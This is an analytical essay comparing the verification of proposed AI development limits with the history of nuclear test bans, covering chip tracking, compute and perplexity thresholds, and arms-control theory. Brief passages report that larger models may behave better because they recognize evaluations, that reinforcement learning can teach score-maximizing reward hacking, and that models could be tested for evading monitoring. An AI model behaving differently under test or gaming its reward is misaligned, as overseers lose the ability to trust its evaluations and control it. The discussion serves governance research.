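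Companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, but secrecy limits what the public learns. In November 2026 the evaluation organization METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a report on how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the report, METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A rival government would presumably get less access than METR did and would be less willing to accept a conclusion without the evidence.

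### Counting chips and chip-hours

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes finding the chips first. Inspectors could do this now by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none leave. In time, inspectors might locate chips remotely by timing the signals they exchange with servers around the world, since the delay limits how far a chip can be from each server. This would spare the host the visits, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else.

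Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because few companies make the chips and the supply chain is narrow. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Small data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together do what used to require a single large one.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can account for how they are used. The owner declares what each chip did, the inspectors verify as much as they can, and together they work out how many chip-hours remain unexplained. If those hours are too few for a forbidden run, the owner has shown compliance without anyone watching every calculation.

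An error rate that is harmless in one data center can be serious across a whole country. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million chip-days, and a site with 30,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days a month. If inspectors can account for 95% of those, 45,000 a month are left, and the owner would need more than five years to complete the run with them. Twenty such sites working together would need about three months.

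Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering a user's question produces only a little text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to chips outside it. Such a group could still serve customers but would be nearly useless for a large shared training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. Engineers could probably build the system with small changes to existing technology.

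A secure processor beside each chip could check more, for instance whether the chip's memory matches the declared work. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that developers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. They also consider agreements that require tests of finished models. Inspectors would need to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. Protected areas inside some current chips could help with this, though a well-equipped government might be able to defeat them. Even a secure test would reveal little if its questions were poor, and the science of evaluating models is still young.

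Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Most of the mechanisms still need years of research, but inspectors can make up for missing technology with more access. Scher and Thiergart are less confident about a ban on large training runs, which they call difficult to verify against a state that is trying to cheat.

### Why a compute limit is weaker than a yield limit

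The 150 kt limit applied to the explosion itself, and a kiloton was the same in 1990 as in 1974. Training compute is only one input to a model, and its effect changes over time. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a fixed limit would permit a model that would originally have required eight times the limit.

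President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, stated that most of the Claude models released that year had each been trained with fewer operations than that, in many cases far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier, yet they fell below a threshold chosen in 2023 to catch the most powerful models.

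Developers can also shift their effort to a different stage of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, January 2025) warned that governments were writing rules on the assumption that better models would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. The warning was sound, since after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, Epoch AI's index of capabilities rose by 14 points a year at the frontier, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But Caputo's suggestion that gains from pretraining might be stalling has not held up, because OpenAI's pretraining results improved sharply in 2026.

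This change resembles the move to underground testing, except that AI developers changed methods because the new ones worked better, not because a treaty pushed them. It shows that developers could get around a limit on pretraining, but not that anyone has used these methods to evade one. Developers under such a limit would have an additional reason to use them.

Negotiators could try to cover all the stages by limiting the compute a company uses to improve capabilities in any way. They would then have to define such work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that companies can't evade by relabeling their projects. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield propose a narrower one that leaves room for safety research and outside users, but they would rather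 count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The American and Soviet governments solved a similar problem in 1976 by putting the same cap on "peaceful" explosions as on weapon tests.

Even a well-enforced limit on compute might slow progress less than its size suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that each further step in capability requires multiplying the compute. If a step takes ten times as much compute, a developer who gives up half loses only about 0.3 of a step. On this view, capability is a little like seismic magnitude, which falls by only a fraction of a unit when an explosion's yield is halved.

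### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers limit the quality of the pretrained model instead of the compute used to train it. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts a text that its developers kept out of the training data. For each token in the text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is the average of −log *p* over all the tokens, so a lower figure means better predictions.

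OpenAI published figures for its models going back to GPT-3.5. The second column below converts each figure into the typical probability the model gave to the right token, assuming the figures use natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful step-by-step reasoning |
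| About 0.76 | 47% | A later model: groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to meet a stated milestone. On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed people, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. They did not give a number for the first limit or say who would enforce it. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence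 Control Question* (2026).

Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because it falls when algorithms improve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone because a large part of recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in perplexity as a measure. Reasoning makes a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. Some of any text is inherently unpredictable, which puts a floor under perplexity, but nobody knows where that floor is. Near it, a tiny improvement may mean a large gain in ability. Pachocki also stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Negotiators who set a limit of 0.70 would therefore not know which abilities they were preventing.

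Different companies' figures are also hard to compare. OpenAI calculated its figures by testing on its internal computer code, which outsiders do not have, and developers divide text into tokens in different ways. The same number could mean different things at different companies, much as the same seismic magnitude meant different yields in Nevada and Kazakhstan. To check a limit, inspectors would need a common test text that no developer had trained on, and access to the raw model before its later training. Perplexity leaves no physical trace, so they would depend on the developer to provide the model and to say truthfully which model it was.

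### Kaplan's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that pretraining loss is a poor limit by itself because it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which can be large. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index.

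| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

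Kaplan also expects a limit to give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. A limit meant to make AI safer could thus push developers toward a riskier kind of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points to another of Anthropic's objections, that developers held at a limit could spend the time finding better training methods. They might then advance very quickly once someone raised the limit.

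Developers could game the measure itself. Kaplan cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, where they note that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter "Z". A developer could let a model make poor predictions of something that counts toward the score but hardly matters for ability. They still favor a perplexity limit as one part of a larger system, and think it is harder to game than a rule that only requires developers to argue that their model is safe.

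These objections are strong against a limit on perplexity alone, but OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements. Kaplan's examples also come from 2024 and 2025, when reinforcement learning produced most of the gains. According to thezvi, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then improved quickly. A perplexity limit set in 2023 would have missed the main source of progress over the next two years. A limit in late 2026 would restrict more, at least until developers changed methods again.

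Kaplan would combine capability tests on fully trained models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, resident outside auditors, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build the next. Anthropic had already published related figures in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August. Safety work had received 6% of the computing used for such research in one week of July. These figures describe the pace of development more directly than perplexity, but they depend on judgments about what counts as leading a project or as safety work. Only people inside the company can make the measurements, though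 Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations monitor them.

### Harder to detect than a nuclear test, and easier

Seismologists could tell within a fraction of a second when a Soviet test took place, but without a comparable signal from AI training, outsiders have trouble confirming even when it starts. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. It concedes that a false statement in Anthropic's stock-market prospectus would carry legal risk, which is a reason to believe that the company postponed something. But that assurance comes from securities law rather than measurement, and it would mean little between rival governments.

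AI models can also behave differently when they are being tested, whereas a bomb's yield is the same whether or not anyone measures it. In Anthropic's automated tests, its larger recent models showed slightly less misaligned behavior than its smaller ones, but Kaplan warned that they were also better at recognizing an evaluation. A good score may therefore partly reflect a model behaving well because it recognizes the test.

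In other respects, an AI monitor has advantages. A nuclear explosion is over almost instantly, while a large training run lasts for months and requires many chips, a lot of power and a skilled staff. If inspectors and intelligence agencies had a 1% chance of noticing a secret run each day, and the days were independent, they would have about a 60% chance of noticing it within 90 days. The days might not be independent, since a site that is well hidden on the first day may stay well hidden.

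Frontier AI training has become more dependent on physical infrastructure than Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison suggest. Fujimoto and Benz cite their view that nuclear weapons need large physical infrastructure, while AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. Few companies make the chips used for frontier training, and inspectors could count new ones as they leave the factory. Smuggling, which ChinaTalk lists among the ways Chinese developers obtain American chips, would still leave gaps in the count. Scher and Thiergart's method also needs an initial inventory, and inspectors would have to find every chip sold before then or take it on trust.

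## Whether the test-ban record shows that AI agreements can bind

Skeptics of AI agreements say that governments accepted limits on nuclear testing only where they gave up little, moved their tests elsewhere, and then used doubts about verification to avoid further limits. Optimists answer that once governments funded monitoring, it became far better than most people expected in 1958, and that North Korea is the only state known to have tested since 1998. Both sides have a good deal of evidence, but the skeptics' evidence is mostly from before 1990, while the optimists' is mostly from later.

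### Limits that cost little

The record up to 1990 closely fits the skeptical reading. The superpowers tested about as often after the 1963 treaty as before it, and the 150 kt limit did little to interfere with American weapon designs. In the 1980s American officials misused the uncertainty about Soviet yields, though it is less clear how many did so to delay a complete ban.

But the parties mostly kept to the limits they had accepted. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no clear, prominent case of a state violating a test ban. However, debris from Soviet and American underground tests did cross borders, in breach of the 1963 treaty. The main possible exception Baker names is the "Vela incident" of 1979, when an American satellite recorded what looked like the flash of a nuclear explosion over the ocean south of Africa. The evidence about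 its cause is still mixed.

The 1963 treaty held partly because it was easy to obey. A government that could lawfully test underground had little reason to risk a secret test in the air. An AI agreement that limited pretraining but not reinforcement learning might hold for the same reason. Developers would probably comply, and they would keep improving their models through reinforcement learning.

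### Why the testing stopped

The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990, Britain in November 1991 and the United States in September 1992. Governments had not yet negotiated the CTBT, and the CTBTO's staff did not start work until 1997, so the international monitoring network cannot be why these three countries stopped. Older monitoring systems may have helped, since they allowed each government to be fairly sure that the others were not conducting large tests.

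The end of the Cold War fits the dates much better. The Soviet Union was running out of money, and Kazakhstan closed the Semipalatinsk site in August 1991. The United States had less need for new warheads, and in 1992 Congress suspended tests for nine months. President Clinton later extended the suspension. Britain had been testing in Nevada, so the American halt stopped British tests too.

Simulation does more to explain why the halt lasted. After its last test, the United States spent billions of dollars on supercomputers and laboratory experiments to maintain its warheads. The clearest evidence comes from France, which resumed testing in 1995. President Jacques Chirac said this final series would let the country rely on simulation afterwards. China tested until July 1996, less than two months before the CTBT opened for signature. Both countries finished their tests before they signed,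 much as the superpowers had tested their large weapons before the 150 kt limit took effect. This supports the skeptics, because these governments accepted a complete ban when they needed tests less.

India and Pakistan are harder to explain. They have not signed the treaty, they have far less test data than the United States, and their rivalry outlasted the Cold War. Yet neither has tested since May 1998. Other governments imposed sanctions on both after those tests, so they probably refrain partly because they expect another test to bring political penalties. Monitoring makes those penalties more likely, because a test of any substantial size is hard to deny. Monitoring did not deter North Korea, which tested openly.

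States can also restrain themselves when nobody can check them. Baker describes a 2002 treaty in which the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their strategic weapons but created no verification system. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russian compliance without the inspections under an older treaty. They expected Russia to comply anyway, because maintaining its arsenal was expensive.

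Less demand for tests therefore probably explains most of the halt, and simulation made it easier for the most experienced states to go on without testing. Monitoring reassured each government that the others had stopped. The American accusation against China suggests this reassurance matters, since the dispute is about a signal too weak for the CTBTO's network to identify.

AI developers are in a very different position from weapons designers in 1992. They want to train more models and make them more capable, and they have no substitute for training as useful as simulation was to the weapons laboratories. A limit on AI now would have to restrain an activity in high demand, which the test bans seldom did.

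### Why inspection is hard to accept

Rivals rarely agree not to arm, even though both could save money by doing so. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse to give each other enough access to confirm compliance, because inspectors with such access may also learn things that would help the inspectors' side in a war. They consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a state could prove its compliance by allowing enough access.

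In their model, one state could arm secretly while the other watches. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal without inspections is possible if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be armed than under punishment, and *S* is the two sides' combined gain from a deal. The left side of the formula measures what the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side measures the temptation to cheat.

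Suppose λ is 0.1, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10, in arbitrary units. The temptation is 4. If the watching state's satellites and spies detect 20% of attempts, the left side is 2.8 and the deal fails. The deal can hold only if they detect at least one-third of attempts.

Inspections could raise the detection rate to 80%, which would make the left side 8.2 if nothing else changed. But the inspectors' government might also learn how to win a war with smaller losses. Avoiding a war would then be worth less, so *S* would shrink. If *S* fell to 4, the left side would be about 3.3, and the deal would fail despite much better detection.

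Coe and Vaynman compare this theory with several arms races. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in places where spies could see them. They did not agree to limit aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to making military ones, and only inspectors could have detected the switch. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its stocks of war material had become.

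Inspections became acceptable when negotiators found ways to limit what inspectors could learn. The 1987 INF Treaty banned a class of missiles on mobile launchers, which could escape satellites by moving at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided it could not accept them in its own sensitive plants. It later proposed monitoring just one missile factory, with a sensor that would detect a banned missile but not reveal the design of permitted ones.

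### The Soviet fear of espionage

The 1963 treaty mostly fits the theory. It banned tests that governments could largely monitor from outside and left out those that seemed to need inspectors on Soviet soil. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman cite a top-secret American paper from that year, which concluded that the Soviet government worried about inspectors mainly for military reasons, because access to its territory might help the United States find targets. In 1959 the Soviet Union had accepted inspections in Antarctica, where they did not threaten its military secrets, so it evidently did not oppose all inspections on principle.

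American proposals were not always sincere either. According to the appendix, the United States sometimes called for inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse.

The theory explains the 1980s less well. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic politics obstructs arms control only because inspections are usually so risky. But in that decade the White House rejected a plan for seismic stations in the Soviet Union that carried little risk, since the stations would have revealed little about military forces.

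### What inspectors could learn in a data center

Data centers are hard to hide, like the warships of the interwar period. But their owners can switch them to forbidden work without any visible change, as the owners of interwar aircraft factories could, so a rival government would need some form of access.

This access could be riskier than a visit to a missile base, because an inspector who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the model itself. Even a list of data centers could be dangerous if another state might attack them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a proposal for "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would deter a state from seeking dominance. A government that expected such attacks would have much the same reason to exclude inspectors as the Soviet Union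 had.

Other governments might also misunderstand a refusal to admit inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed UN inspectors at presidential palaces and security offices. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him, while senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government that kept inspectors out of a data center might be hiding a forbidden training run, or just protecting its models.

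Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that would report only whether a state was complying. This could work if both sides trusted the monitor to be competent and impartial. The sensors and network taps that Baker and colleagues describe could do a similar job once they are secure enough.

### Baker's case for optimism

Baker's 2023 study reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Baker did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. The study compares verification under three groups of treaties: test bans, treaties limiting American and Soviet or Russian weapons, and treaties under which most other states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The strongest widely used verification system in each group has had no known major failure.

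Earlier verification systems did miss secret programs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first concentrated on nuclear facilities that states had declared, and Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret ones. Part of Iraq's program operated in buildings next to declared facilities. Other governments discovered how advanced the program was only after the Gulf War, and then agreed to give inspectors greater powers. Even with these powers, the IAEA usually learned of suspicious sites from national intelligence agencies. Inspectors who checked only declared AI chips could miss undeclared ones in the same way.

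Baker considers three obstacles to checking AI chips: secrecy, cost, and the lack of legal precedents. For each one, Baker finds a nuclear treaty that overcame a comparable obstacle. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Later, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile under soft covers that hid their design. The major missile treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year, whereas in 1963 the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

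Baker's conclusion depends on engineers developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data. It also depends on governments setting up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly. The IAEA developed this way, starting with research reactors and later covering all declared nuclear facilities.

This is a good argument that AI verification is possible, but weaker evidence that it would work. States have rarely tried to cheat under the strongest nuclear systems, so those systems have had little testing. Baker also takes the solutions from different treaties, but an AI agreement would have to overcome all three obstacles at once.

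### How far the comparison holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point to several differences.

AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear explosions have almost no civilian use that governments still want. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states that want to limit military competition without losing valuable civilian uses. This is probably the most serious difference between AI and nuclear testing, because states kept to test bans most readily when they gave up little.

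Another difference, which seems less serious, is that private companies lead AI development, while governments ran the nuclear tests. IAEA inspectors already check privately owned nuclear plants, and a government that signs an agreement can pass laws to bind its companies. Companies with money at stake may lobby against an agreement, but institutions in the American weapons program also opposed a test ban.

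AI changes much faster than the physics of explosions. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cybersecurity capabilities double every five months. If that rate continued through negotiations as long as those of 1958–63, these capabilities would double twelve times, increasing about 4,000-fold, and any fixed limit would be badly out of date. Baker's history offers a partial solution. The IAEA could adopt some changes to inspections by majority vote, while changes that needed national ratification took years longer.

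Experts also disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, whereas after Hiroshima it was clear that a nuclear weapon could destroy a city, and scientists could measure fallout. Even a clear danger may not lead to an agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

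Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, because nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, examples of failed policies, and precedents for ambitious proposals. That is reasonable, but it does not show that states would keep an AI agreement. Hatz also included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, which probably excluded many people who see few lessons in it.

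### Proposals to pace AI

Several people have recently proposed "pacing" AI development, which means slowing it enough for safety work to keep up. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that companies should improve their models more slowly. Under his plan, outside evaluators would first get permanent, employee-like access to each leading company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

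Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, proposes rules for American legislation. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models. The authorities could block training if a model's capabilities passed certain limits without matching safeguards. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

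These proposals need different amounts of verification.

| Proposal | What someone would have to verify | Does the verification exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's rules for American companies | Tests, training and waiting periods inside each company | Partly; some companies already admit evaluators, but tests of models are still imperfect |
| Amodei's coordination with authoritarian governments | Large training runs in rival countries | No, at least not against a determined state |
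| The employees' letter | Whether developers in different countries keep to an agreed pace | Not yet; the letter asks for help to develop the tools |
| António Guterres's global framework | Whatever limits governments adopt | Depends on the limits; no system exists for strict ones |

The last proposal came on November 23, when UN Secretary-General Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

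Critics want stronger limits than Amodei does. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first. The United States could enforce a ban on its own companies without foreign inspectors, but Americans would need verification to be confident that other countries had stopped too.

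China is the main difficulty for any international agreement on AI. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", including through controls on chips. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will reject a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual one. The test-ban record supports Salib's first claim, since China and France, both far behind the superpowers, refused to sign the 1963 treaty.

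The threat might not work. NDTV notes that China could restrict exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. Chip controls could also make later verification harder by encouraging China to make more of its own chips, in factories where it might not admit inspectors. A large American lead might still allow time for safety work, but it would give China a reason to see pacing as a way for the United States to stay ahead.

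Better verification alone would not solve this problem. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that rivals must first be open to a deal in principle, and expresses doubt that today's nuclear powers are. Researchers can still prepare for when governments become more willing. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) already examines what the two countries could verify together, drawing on the countries' past cooperation.

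The history of seismology suggests starting work on verification early, since Project Vela and the international network began before governments had agreed on a treaty that needed them. The employees' letter asks for similar preparation. Fist and colleagues also recommend developing verification technology now, although they are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. Guterres's one-year deadline leaves too little time to build a system that could catch a determined cheater, but a first agreement could begin with something easier to check, such as reports on large data centers.
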